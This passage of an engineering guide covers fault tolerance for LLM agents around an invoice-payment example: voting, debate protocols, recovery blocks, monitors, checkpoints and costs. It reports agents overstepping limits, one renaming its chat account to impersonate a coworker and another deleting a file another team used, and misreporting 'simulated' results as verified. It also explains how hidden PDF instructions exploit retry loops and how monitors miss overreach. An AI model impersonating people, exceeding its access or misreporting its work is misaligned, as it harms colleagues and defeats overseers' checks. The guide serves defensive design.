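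The method assumes that no agent has more than *F* bad neighbours and that the network has enough links to stay connected after the filtering. Under these assumptions, Lee and colleagues prove that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scored answer from a reliable agent. This doesn't guarantee that the answers are true. An agent keeps a false answer if it finds that answer convincing, and an overconfident agent can discard the right answers it receives.

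Lee and colleagues compared SAC with the stated-confidence version of CP-WBFT. In most tests, the seven agents were four strong honest ones, two weak honest ones and one attacker that gave a weak model's answers with a claimed confidence of 1.0. In the last test in the table, GPT-5.6 Sol ran the four honest agents, and the other three were attackers. All the agents could exchange messages with each other for six rounds. The middle columns show how often the group's final majority was right.

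| Test | CP-WBFT | SAC | Strong agents in SAC, before and after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MATH problems | 43.0% | 80.0% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | 16.7% | 83.3% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500 | 47.2% | 74.4% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025, competition maths | 0% | 76.7% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025, competition maths | 10.0% | 93.3% | 100% → 93% |

The results confirm the objection to stated confidence. On the AIME problems, one attacker that always claimed to be certain left the group with no right answers.

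These results make a weaker case for discussion. SAC protected the strong agents from most of the damage, but they were less accurate after discussion than before it in four of the five tests. In the HMMT test, the four honest agents all started with the right answer to every problem, so a trusted vote counter would have been right every time, by four votes to three. After six rounds of discussion, the majority was wrong on 6.7% of the problems. With *n* agents and *T* rounds, SAC takes *n*(1 + 2*T*) model calls, which is 91 here, while the vote would have needed only the first seven.

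The attacker in these tests repeated poor answers and did not try to persuade anyone. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test in which one persuasive member cut debate accuracy from 69% to 25%. Accuracy recovered to 46% with a trimming filter, 37% with SAC and 32% with CP-WBFT, but to 69% when the researchers had trained the other members to resist persuasion.

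### When discussion is worth its risk

If the builder has a trusted voter and every replica can answer the question alone, separate answers are better. They take fewer calls, limit a bad replica to one vote, and preserve disagreements that can stop the agent. The invoice readers fit this case because they all receive the same PDF and return short values that code can compare.

Discussion helps more when no single model has all the information, as in the reading test where each model saw part of the text. Even then, the orchestrator can often collect the pieces in typed fields and give them to one call, which gives the models less opportunity to persuade one another. Organisations that share an agent but don't trust a common voter may also need their models to exchange answers. Code should then pick the result by a fixed rule, since the models in *Can AI Agents Agree?* often failed to agree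 on a number even when none of them was faulty.

A third suitable case is a problem whose solution is hard to find but easy to check. Models in a group can argue freely about a mathematical proof if a proof checker determines whether the proof is accepted, because persuasive arguments don't affect the checker's result.

A builder who wants discussion for other tasks can limit the risk by recording every replica's first answer before the discussion starts. The orchestrator then pays only if enough of those first answers match, and the discussion can cancel a payment but never authorize one. In the *MADBench* case, only two of the five agents first recommended paying, so a rule requiring three would have blocked the payment. A bad member could still talk the others out of a legitimate payment, but the orchestrator could send that invoice to a person.

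## Checkers, monitors and recovery

Some answers besides mathematical proofs are also easier to check than to find. It takes some work to find two numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. In such cases, the orchestrator can check each output instead of comparing it with others. A check needs only one right output, whereas a majority vote needs most of them to be right. If a model solves a problem on 10% of tries and code always recognises a solution, 22 independent tries give a 90% chance of success, but a right answer would almost never win a majority of those tries.

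The drawback is that someone has to write the check. Avižienis points out that one voting rule can serve any program, while each job needs its own acceptance test. Some jobs are also hard to test. Code can confirm that the figures in a summary appear in the source, but not that the summary includes everything important.

### Recovery blocks

Brian Randell introduced the *recovery block* in 1975, in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*. A recovery block combines an acceptance test with several ways of doing the same job, called *alternates*.

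1. Save the program's state.
2. Run the first alternate.
3. Apply the acceptance test to the result.
4. If the result fails the test, or the alternate crashes or takes too long, restore the saved state and run the next alternate.
5. If no alternate passes, report a failure to the surrounding program.

For the invoice reader, a recovery block might look like this:

```
ensure   account is in the supplier register
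         and amount equals the purchase order
by       model A reads the text of the PDF
else by  model B reads an image of the page
else     hold the invoice for a person
```

Restoring the state here means deleting model A's output from the task's record, so that model B starts from the invoice alone.

Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, worked out how reliable this is. Suppose each alternate is wrong with probability *f*, and the test misses a wrong result with probability *g*, all independently. If the test never rejects a right result, an alternate fails it with probability *d* = *f*(1 − *g*). With *N* alternates:

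> P(a wrong result passes) = *fg*(1 + *d* + … + *d*ᴺ⁻¹) ≈ *fg*
>
> P(no alternate passes) = *d*ᴺ

If *f* is 1% and *g* is 5%, a system with a single alternate accepts a wrong result 0.05% of the time and stops 0.95% of the time. Adding a second alternate reduces how often it stops to about 0.009%, but it still accepts a wrong result 0.05% of the time. Extra alternates therefore improve liveness but not safety, which depends on the test.

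The formula leaves out systematic errors that affect the test and every alternate. If these occur with probability *F*, they add *F* to the rate of wrong results. Melliar-Smith expected most of the faults left in thoroughly tested flight software to be of this kind, and concluded that recovery blocks alone could not make the software reliable enough.

A quick test can also be too weak. One of the report's example tests accepts a list as sorted if the items are in order and their sum has not changed. A faulty program that turns 4, 1 into 2, 3 would pass. Melliar-Smith adds that a test should confirm that nothing else has changed. An agent in Gray Swan's tests freed up disk space by deleting a file that another team was using, and it would have passed a test that measured only free space.

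### Simplex: a simple program behind a complex one

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* describes a related design that pairs a complex program nobody can fully verify with a simple one proved correct. In Sha's sorting example, a fast, unverified program can rearrange the items only through a verified component that cannot add, delete or change them, so one pass through the list is enough to check the order. If the order is wrong or the program takes too long, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead.

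That version is close to a recovery block. But when software controls a machine, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's *Simplex* architecture therefore checks whether the command would leave the machine in a safe state, one from which the simple controller could still take over. Boeing did not have several teams write the same software for the 777, but its flight controls have a normal and a secondary controller, which Sha describes as an example of this approach. The normal controller is sophisticated, while the secondary one uses control laws that had flown on the 747 for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

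For the invoice agent, the simple controller could be a short program that pays a registered supplier the exact amount of an open order and holds everything else for a person to review. A model could handle less regular cases, such as part deliveries and early-payment discounts. Code would allow the model's payment if it goes to a registered supplier, a person can cancel it for a day afterward, and the remaining balance covers all open orders. These conditions show that the company can recover from a wrong payment, not that the payment is right. If the model's proposal breaks a condition or arrives too late, the controller takes over. The model must have no way to change the controller or the conditions.

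### What each check trusts

An acceptance test replaces trust in the output with trust in whatever the test relies on. The table ranks checks roughly from most to least dependable.

| Check | What must be right | How a bad output can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup in the supplier register | The register and the code that reads it | Someone has entered a false account number |
| Proof checker | The checker and the statement to prove | The proof is valid, but the statement isn't what the user meant |
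| Test suite | The tests and their expected results | No test covers the fault |
| A different model | The reviewer's judgment and the evidence it receives | Both models make the same mistake, or hostile text fools both |
| The same model | The model that may have caused the error | The model repeats its mistake |

Test suites are less dependable than they look. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) found that an earlier study had defined tests for 533 pairs of correct and buggy programs but never run them. The checking code had passed every program that loaded, including 252 of the buggy ones. When Farrag ran the tests, no buggy program passed. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official checkers of six agent benchmarks and found errors that made them too strict or, more often, too lenient.

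Even so, code is usually better than a model at checking anything code can check. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) planted errors in records of how models had analysed security flaws. For three of the stages in these records, fixed rules caught every planted error without a false alarm. A comparable system with GPT-4.1 as the judge caught 10% to 75% of the errors, depending on the stage and the type of flaw.

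### How often model reviewers miss planted errors

Published miss rates for model reviewers range from about 1% to 80%, and much of the difference seems to come from what they review.

At the low end, Farrag had six small models from 2026 review short Python and Java programs. After corrections to the benchmark's labels, they accepted only 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones, or 5.9% when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict. Farrag also summarises a study of twelve models that reviewed circuit designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

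At the high end, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Reviewers found an average of 20% to 40% of the errors, depending on the model and set-up. They had to locate five separate errors in each piece, some of them omissions, whereas Farrag's reviewers only had to decide whether a program met a precise requirement. GPT-5.4 found 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the missing functions. Song's reviewers were also older models than Farrag's.

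Song's results give some support for using a reviewer from a different model family. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from another family, found fewer errors in Claude's work than Claude itself did. The automatic scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4 over Claude, because it looked for Korean keywords and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

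A model that reviews its own work has a further handicap. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same errors either in a model's own output or in text from someone else. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct elsewhere. Inserting a word that signals a change of mind reduced this gap by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't use it. *Coding Triangle* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 tended to judge its own programs correct. Simply moving the review to a new session may not help much, since Song found no significant difference between reviews in new and original sessions.

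The evidence a reviewer receives can matter more than which model does the reviewing. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built 637 pairs of agent runs, each consisting of a run with a planted fault and a clean version of the same run. All the reviewing systems in the table used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Reviewer | Faults caught | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
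| Autorubric, sees the final response | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric, also sees the record of the run | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, inspects the final state | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf, also sees the record of the run | 74% | 7% |
| SAURON, checks each claim against its source | 97% | 2% |

In SAURON, the researchers' system, one model call gathers evidence and proposes claims, such as "the lookup returned $200". Code checks exact claims against the stored value, and a separate call, which sees only the claim and the passage it cites, judges the rest. A verdict can rest only on claims that pass. The faults were artificial and came from the researchers' own test suite, so the 97% may not hold elsewhere. But the large gain from adding the record suggests that an invoice reviewer should receive the purchase order and the lookup results, not just the drafter's account of them.

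An orchestrator should not apply a reviewer's correction automatically. Farrag's reviewers proposed 121 fixes for programs with no known defect, and 35 of the fixed programs failed their tests or did not run.

### Repeated Checking with Regeneration

If one model reviewer is unreliable, a builder can use several and regenerate the output when they reject it. Watts and Sokol call this Repeated Checking with Regeneration (RCR) in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026). A model generates an output, and *n* checkers each approve or reject it. If at least *k* approve, the orchestrator uses the output. Otherwise, the model generates a new one, and the process repeats until an output passes.

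Let *b* be the share of generated outputs that are bad, *a*<sub>g</sub> and *a*<sub>b</sub> the chances that one checker approves a good or a bad output, and *c* the cost of one check relative to generating one output. If the checkers are independent, a good output passes with probability

> *p*<sub>g</sub> = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *a*<sub>g</sub><sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *a*<sub>g</sub>)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

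where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the *n* checkers. The same formula with *a*<sub>b</sub> gives *p*<sub>b</sub> for a bad output. Then:

> Failure rate = *b* *p*<sub>b</sub> / (*b* *p*<sub>b</sub> + (1 − *b*) *p*<sub>g</sub>)
>
> Cost = (1 + *nc*) / (*b* *p*<sub>b</sub> + (1 − *b*) *p*<sub>g</sub>)

The failure rate is the share of accepted outputs that are bad. The denominator in both formulas is the chance that a round ends in acceptance. A strict threshold lowers that chance, so it takes more rounds to get an accepted output.

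In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved an algebra problem whose answer is 7, and a scripted user then insisted that the answer was 5. The model's second answer was wrong 62 times out of 100, so a majority vote would probably have failed. The checkers, also GPT-4o-mini, saw only the problem and the final answer. They approved 72.9% of right answers and 20.6% of wrong ones, and a check cost 29% as much as an answer. The formulas then give:

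| Approvals needed | Wrong among accepted answers | Cost, compared with no checks |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 62% | 1 |
| 3 of 6 | 15% | 6.5 |
| 4 of 6 | 3.7% | 8.8 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.7% | 12.0 |

Watts and Sokol ran the system until it had accepted 1,000 answers, of which 15.6% were wrong, at a cost of 6.61. They give the threshold as four of six, but their predictions and results fit three of six. In a second test, a customer-service bot had to protect a password, and 3.2% of accepted replies leaked it, compared with a predicted 2.2%. The builder can save money by running the checkers one at a time and stopping when the result is settled.

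### When the checkers share a blind spot

The second prediction was too low partly because some bad outputs are more convincing than others. If an output fools one checker, it is more likely to fool the next, just as a hard input makes several program versions fail together. Watts and Sokol allow for this by estimating a separate chance of passing, *p*<sub>*j*</sub>, for each output *j* in a sample:

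> Failure rate = sum of *p*<sub>*j*</sub> over the bad outputs / sum of *p*<sub>*j*</sub> over all outputs

This raises the estimated cost of reaching one failure in a trillion from 50 to 109 times that of an unchecked answer in the algebra test, and from 41 to 160 times in the password test. Even these figures are extrapolated from samples of 100 and 50 outputs, which would probably miss a type of bad output that occurs once in a thousand.

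Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending rises, but only if the output that checkers approve most often is a good one. In the invented example below, 2% of invoice readings are bad, and a checker approves 95% of good readings and 20% of bad ones. In the last column, all checkers approve the same 10% of bad readings, and each approves 11% of the remaining bad readings, so the average approval rate for bad readings is still 20%.

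| Approvals needed | Wrong per million accepted, independent checkers | Wrong per million accepted, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 4,280 | 4,280 |
| 4 of 5 | 140 | 2,100 |
| 8 of 10 | 2 | 2,060 |

Because the checkers share a blind spot, adding more of them cannot reduce errors much below 2,000 per million. Panels of judges have the same problem because their errors are strongly correlated. The builder needs a check that relies on a different source of information, such as the supplier register.

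### Why retries help an attacker

RCR also relies on each new output having a fresh chance of being good. If a hidden notice in the PDF fools the reader every time, *b* is 100%, and so is the failure rate, whatever *n* and *k* are. The loop keeps generating the attacker's account number until enough checkers wrongly approve it.

With six checkers like those in the algebra test and a threshold of four, a bad output passes in 1.9% of rounds. An attacker whose text always fools the reader has a 5.6% chance of succeeding within three rounds and an even chance within 37, and will eventually succeed if the orchestrator sets no limit. A register lookup doesn't have this weakness, because it rejects the same false number every time.

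A low retry limit blocks little legitimate work, since chance errors rarely happen twice in a row. When the limit is reached, the orchestrator should hold the invoice, not just the rejected output. It should also count failed attempts per supplier, because an attacker can get a new set of tries by resending the invoice.

### Thirty-six real alarms out of 436

A *monitor* is a checker that examines every call and raises an alarm when one looks bad. At the assumed error rate of 0.1%, a batch of 10,000 invoices involves 40,000 calls, of which 40 are bad. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of bad calls and wrongly flags 1% of good ones:

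> Real alarms: 0.90 × 40 = 36
>
> False alarms: 0.01 × 39,960 ≈ 400

Only 36 of the 436 alarms (8.3%) are real, because good calls outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1. Even SAURON's 97% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 838 alarms, of which 39 would be real.

Most monitors give a score, and the builder chooses the threshold that triggers an alarm. The first and last rows below are invented.

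| Threshold | Bad calls caught | Good calls flagged | Alarms | Share real | Bad calls missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 5% | 2,037 | 2% | 1 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 436 | 8% | 4 |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 68 | 41% | 12 |

The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. If 8.3% of alarms are real and each real one would lose €14,800, the average loss per alarm is about €1,220, which is well worth a few minutes of someone's time. For a €20 invoice, the average loss is €1.65. The threshold can therefore be lower for large payments.

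Reviewing 436 alarms at three minutes each takes about 22 hours, and a person who finds eleven false alarms for every real one may start approving payments out of habit. A second check of the flagged calls, if it is as accurate as the first and independent of it, leaves about 36 alarms, 32 of them real, but lets four more bad calls through. In practice, the checks may not be fully independent, because an odd invoice layout may set off both. Each alarm should show the person the evidence, such as the account number on the invoice next to the one in the register.

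A check that crashes must count as a failed check. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that in 25 of 58 published failures of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter had blocked a call by the coordinating agent. The surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, instead of reporting a failure.

### Going back to a checkpoint

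Catching a bad call helps only if the agent then removes its effects. Wang and colleagues had a Claude model analyse the full records of 95 failed runs. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the result as verified. In 34 runs the system responded, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but was still based on the same false belief.

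The sample contains only failures, so it would not show recoveries that worked, and the researchers mention checking the model's analysis by hand in only 11 cases. The failures show why restoring a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the agent's state, is often not enough. Wang and colleagues judged that going back to the state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the agent would have repeated the error because the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule. The faults typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run, so the latest checkpoint would often contain the error. The orchestrator has to go back to before the bad call and change something, such as the model, the plan or the input.

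Recovery must also remove everything derived from the bad output. If a model call stores a false note in the agent's long-term memory that a supplier has changed banks, deleting the note doesn't correct a payment plan the agent has already based on it. Melliar-Smith describes two ways to find such results. The system can update a full list of each result's sources as it runs, which makes recovery fast, or it can record only direct sources and trace the links after a failure, which takes less work during normal operation but more during recovery. An orchestrator can keep either kind of record because it supplies every call's input. If a model has merged the false note into a summary, it is safest to delete the summary and rebuild it from clean sources.

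If the reader goes back to an earlier state, the matcher must undo whatever it did with the reader's output, and every call that used the matcher's output must do the same. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, recall that the 1975 paper named this the *domino effect*. A single error can leave a group of interacting programs with no usable checkpoint. The 1975 paper's remedy, the *conversation*, treats their interaction as one unit, with a shared starting point and a shared test at the end. In the invoice agent, the four calls for one invoice can form such a unit. The orchestrator keeps their results separate from other invoices and from long-term memory until the final check passes.

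### Actions that cannot be undone

Restoring the agent's state doesn't change anything outside the agent. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent needed to ask a coworker named Alex Turner a question through the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited for an answer until the run ended. Going back to a checkpoint would have erased the agent's memory of the change but left the account renamed.

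For such effects, the builder needs *compensation*, a new action that offsets the old one. The agent can change the account name back or ask the bank to recall a payment. Compensation may fail or come too late. For example, a correction can't undo the disclosure once the recipient has read a confidential email.

A restored agent may also repeat an action it has already taken. If the orchestrator restores a checkpoint from before a €14,800 payment, the drafter may order the payment again. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request a unique key, so the receiving service can ignore duplicates. Wang and colleagues point out that a model writes its request anew each time, so a key based on the text may not match. The invoice orchestrator should instead build the key from the supplier and the purchase order number. It should record the key before contacting the bank, in a log that restoring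 a checkpoint doesn't erase. If the orchestrator crashes before the bank replies, it can check whether the bank has a payment with that key before trying again.

The agent can also do everything reversible first, such as reading, matching and drafting, and leave the payment until every check has passed. A person can still cancel the payment during the one-day hold.

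## What each design costs and how to choose

Many of the drawbacks of protection, such as the one-day hold on payments, don't appear on a model provider's bill. Replicas and model reviewers add calls and waiting time. Checks stop some good invoices, which a person then has to handle. Restrictive designs such as FIDES and CaMeL leave some tasks unfinished.

Engineers also have to build and maintain the protection. If that takes 15 working days at €600 a day and the agent handles 10,000 invoices a month, it adds €750 per 10,000 invoices in the first year. The new parts, such as the supplier register, can also fail or come under attack.

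### The price of five invoice agents

The example uses Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends as the starting point for most everyday work. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists it at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The token counts below are assumptions.

| Call | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2,000 | 500 | 1.8¢ |
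| Reader | 6,000 | 500 | 3.4¢ |
| Matcher | 3,000 | 500 | 2.2¢ |
| Drafter | 2,000 | 500 | 1.8¢ |

One invoice therefore costs 9.2 cents. The next table gives the bill for 10,000 invoices. In the last column, each set of replicas consists of Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Sol. Google Cloud has sold Gemini 4 Carbon at the same price as Opus 5.5 since December 1, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Sol at half that price.

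| Version | Calls per invoice | Opus 5.5 only | Replicas from three companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4 | $920 | – |
| Rule gates with a supplier register | 4 | $920 | – |
| Signed responses | 4 | $920 | – |
| Three readers and three drafters | 8 | $1,960 | $1,700 |
| Three replicas of every call | 12 | $2,760 | $2,300 |

The third row assumes that the provider signs responses at no charge, which few providers do. The second row leaves out the labor cost of handling held invoices. If the rules hold 3% of good invoices, such as those from new suppliers, and each takes three minutes to handle, the work takes 15 hours per 10,000 invoices, or €600 at €40 an hour.

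The bill depends heavily on output length, which includes the model's reasoning because providers charge for it as output. The unprotected agent would cost $4,520 instead of $920 if each call used 5,000 output tokens instead of 500. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) defines the user's cost by output tokens alone, which would leave out the input charges that make up 57% of the $920.

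Running all four calls on Claude Fable 5.2, at twice the price of Opus 5.5, would cost $1,840. That is less than the cost of running three readers and three drafters on Opus 5.5, so a builder should test the stronger model before paying for replicas.

### Why replicas add less delay than cost

The provider charges for every replica, but if the replicas run at the same time, the orchestrator waits only for the slowest one. Suppose a call takes 4 seconds 90% of the time and 12 seconds otherwise, which averages 4.8 seconds. Three simultaneous calls cost three times as much as one, but the last output arrives after 6.2 seconds on average. A voter that accepts the first two matching outputs can be faster than a single call, because one slow replica doesn't delay it. If the first two outputs to arrive match, the voter waits only 4.2 seconds on average.

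In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) report that five parallel replicas took about 47% longer than one call. They work for Lyzr, which sells agent software. *HACO* (2026) chooses replicas by ranking candidates on capability and reliability and marking down slow ones.

Checks in ordinary code take almost no time. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) measured averages of 0.11 to 0.26 milliseconds per call for its code-level checks, though a register lookup over a network would take longer. Signing adds about 3 milliseconds. A small guard model in *AgentRedBench* (2026) took a median of 39 milliseconds to scan a tool's response. It flagged none of 110 harmless responses, but its false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.7%.

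*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) notes that rule-based checks need little enough computation to allow many retries, but checks that run a simulation do not. It recommends basing the retry limit on how often the same kind of failure recurs. These delays matter little for invoices that wait a day anyway, but they would matter in a customer chat.

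### Caching, waiting and cheaper replicas

Providers charge less for *cached* input, meaning text that the model has recently processed. For Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later use costs 0.05 times the normal price. But according to Anthropic's documentation, the text becomes available only once the first response begins, so replicas sent at the same time cannot share it.

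If the orchestrator starts one reader and the other two a moment later, the input for all three costs 3.2 cents instead of 7.2. However, the saving requires all three to use the same model, so they share that model's systematic errors. Short prompts may not qualify for the saving. Spring (2025), a software project, lists minimum lengths of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens for Claude models of that time.

Any design costs less to run if its requests can wait. Anthropic halves its prices for batch requests, which would lower the unprotected agent's bill to $460. OpenAI takes 30% off for requests that can wait two hours and 40% off for those that can wait eight. The invoice agent's calls depend on one another, so four two-hour waits could add up to eight hours.

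Calling extra replicas only after a disagreement also saves money. Patel and colleagues started with five and went up to 13 when the vote was close, which happened for 11% of actions overall and 8% in financial work. The extra replicas added about 18% to the cost of always running five.

Replicas are inexpensive when they run on cheap models. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs a fortieth as much as Opus 5.5 for prompts of this length, and so does GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's standard price list. Adding one replica of each to the reader and the drafter would cost $26 per 10,000 invoices. But two weak readers can outvote a strong one, so the orchestrator should use the weak readers only to hold payments when the readers disagree. If their mistakes cause 200 needless holds, reviewing them takes a person ten hours and costs €400, so a more accurate replica could be cheaper overall despite its higher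 price.

### What human review costs and catches

Companies that run agents at scale have found that waiting for people causes major delays. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite a report from Anthropic that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. They also calculate that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. Reviewing all 100,000 at three minutes each would take 125 full-time employees.

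Most teams still rely on human checks. In a survey reported in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% used them, 52% used a model as judge and 42% used rules. Some teams send outputs to an expert when the judge's confidence is low and also check a random sample of the rest. The random sample can expose errors in outputs where the judge's confidence was high.

People catch few errors when most of what they approve is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check stopped 89%. The share that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. The comparison may overstate the automated check's advantage, because the testers had none of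 their own projects at risk and Anthropic was promoting the check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

In normal use, people approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. This difference is consistent with the case for asking people to make a few meaningful decisions instead of hundreds of routine ones. It doesn't prove that people notice more danger when they review plans, because a plan also gives them more to object to.

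Reducing an automated check's false alarms can make it miss more overreach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that answers with one token, followed by slower reasoning about whatever the filter flags. The second stage reuses the cached prompt, so it adds little input cost. It lowered the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases of overreach. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

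When an agent gets stuck, it usually needs information from a person more than a takeover. In a survey of agent users, *Atria Dawn* (2026) found that human intervention resolved 76.0% of 588 recorded difficulties and agents recovered alone in 23.0%. People most often added context or diagnosed the problem, and they took over the work in only 0.7% of cases. Participants were recalling their most serious difficulty in each task, so the survey provides little information about small errors that agents fixed unnoticed. For the invoice agent, a hold should include a specific question, such as whether the supplier has confirmed its new bank account by phone.

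### Which designs handle which causes

In this table, "prevents" means the cause cannot produce a bad call, and "detects" means the orchestrator can identify a bad call before acting on it. "Limits" means a bad call may go undetected but can do only restricted harm. "Misses" means the design gives no useful protection.

| Design | Honest error | Prompt injection | Altered call | Misbehaving model |
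|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code in place of a model call | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents |
| Rule gates with a supplier register | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Planner kept away from untrusted text | Misses | Limits | Misses if it hits the planner | Misses if it is the planner |
| Direct connection to the provider | Misses | Misses | Prevents | Misses |
| Signed responses | Misses | Misses | Detects | Misses |
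| Three calls to one model | Detects random errors only | Misses if it works every time | Misses on a shared route | Misses if the fault recurs |
| Three companies' models on separate routes | Detects if they disagree | Detects if they disagree | Detects | Detects if they disagree |
| Review by a model or a person | Detects some | Detects some | Detects some | Detects some |

The first row applies only to the call that the code replaces, and the code can have bugs. Rule gates cover all four causes but depend on correct rules and records.

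### Expected loss per 10,000 invoices

The calculation makes these assumptions:

- Each call is bad on 0.1% of invoices.
- An invoice with an uncorrected bad call leads to one wrong payment of €14,800, and the company recovers nothing.
- Rule gates stop 95% of wrong payments.
- Among three replicas, the majority wins, and wrong replicas all return the same wrong output.
- Signatures expose every altered call, and the agent then stops.

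In the first column of results, every call fails independently. In the second, a shared weakness in the models makes all the calls fail together on 10 invoices. In the third, a router used by every replica alters all the calls on 10 invoices.

| Version | Independent faults | Shared model fault | Shared router fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | €591,000 | €148,000 | €148,000 |
| Rule gates | €29,600 | €7,400 | €7,400 |
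| Signed responses | €591,000 | €148,000 | €0 |
| Three readers and drafters | €297,000 | €148,000 | €148,000 |
| Three replicas of every call | €1,800 | €148,000 | €148,000 |
| Rule gates and three replicas of every call | €90 | €7,400 | €7,400 |

If faults are independent, the unprotected agent makes about 39.9 wrong payments, and a vote of three fails on about 3 jobs in a million. Under the same assumption, replicating only the reader and the drafter halves the loss, because the planner and the matcher remain unprotected. These estimates are high because many bad outputs never lead to a wrong payment.

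The price of tokens hardly affects the choice. If a dollar is worth about a euro, preventing one wrong payment of €14,800 pays for three companies' replicas of every call on about 107,000 invoices. What matters more is how often the replicas fail together. Patel and colleagues give a formula for a group whose errors have correlation *ρ*, where *p* is one replica's error rate:

> Error rate of the vote ≤ (1 − *ρ*) × error rate if independent + *ρp*

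With three replicas of every call and no rule gates, the expected loss is €1,800 at a correlation of 0, about €49,000 at 0.08 (the correlation Patel and colleagues report between model families), and about €232,000 at 0.39 (the average Kohli measured among nine judges). The loss can exceed €148,000 because the four jobs now fail on different invoices. Pairwise correlations don't fully determine how often replicas fail together, so a builder should replace the formula with counts from a co-failure test.

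The formula also casts doubt on the paper's main result. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million actions with up to 13 replicas that are each wrong 5% of the time. At their own correlation of 0.08, the formula allows about 4,000 errors per million. They calculate that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but solving the formula for 13 replicas gives a limit below 0.0001.

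Voting also cannot recover information lost between calls. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that the success rate of a chain of *L* steps is at most *e*<sup>−(*L*−1)*h*</sup>, where *h* measures the loss at each handoff. With four steps and *h* = 0.001, at least about 30 invoices in 10,000 fail even if every vote is right. Passing on the complete fields instead of a summary keeps this loss small and costs much less than running replicas.

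For attacks, the builder should replace the expected loss with the worst case that the rules permit, which was €90,000 in the earlier example.

### An order of decisions

1. **Set the largest acceptable loss.** Write it down with the fault assumption, and decide whether the agent may stop when it is unsure.
2. **Remove unnecessary model calls.** Code can fix the invoice agent's steps and fill in the payment order. That leaves the reader and the matcher, and cuts the bill from $920 to $560.
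3. **Inject faults into the remaining calls.** Rank the calls by the harm their bad outputs cause.
4. **Put rules around the actions.** Start with those that nobody can undo, and calculate the worst case again. If it is now acceptable, the agent may need no replicas.
5. **Restrict what hostile text can reach.** Pass typed fields between calls, and keep the original document away from any call that doesn't need it.
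6. **Secure the route to the model.** Connect directly if possible. Otherwise use an attested router that forwards only to companies running the models themselves, or a provider that signs its responses.
7. **Test the best single model, then small pools.** Add replicas only to high-ranking calls that code cannot check against a record, and only if the test shows that they prevent enough errors.
8. **Plan the human review.** Estimate how many cases the agent will hold each day. If staff cannot examine them properly, improve the checks or give the agent fewer kinds of invoice.

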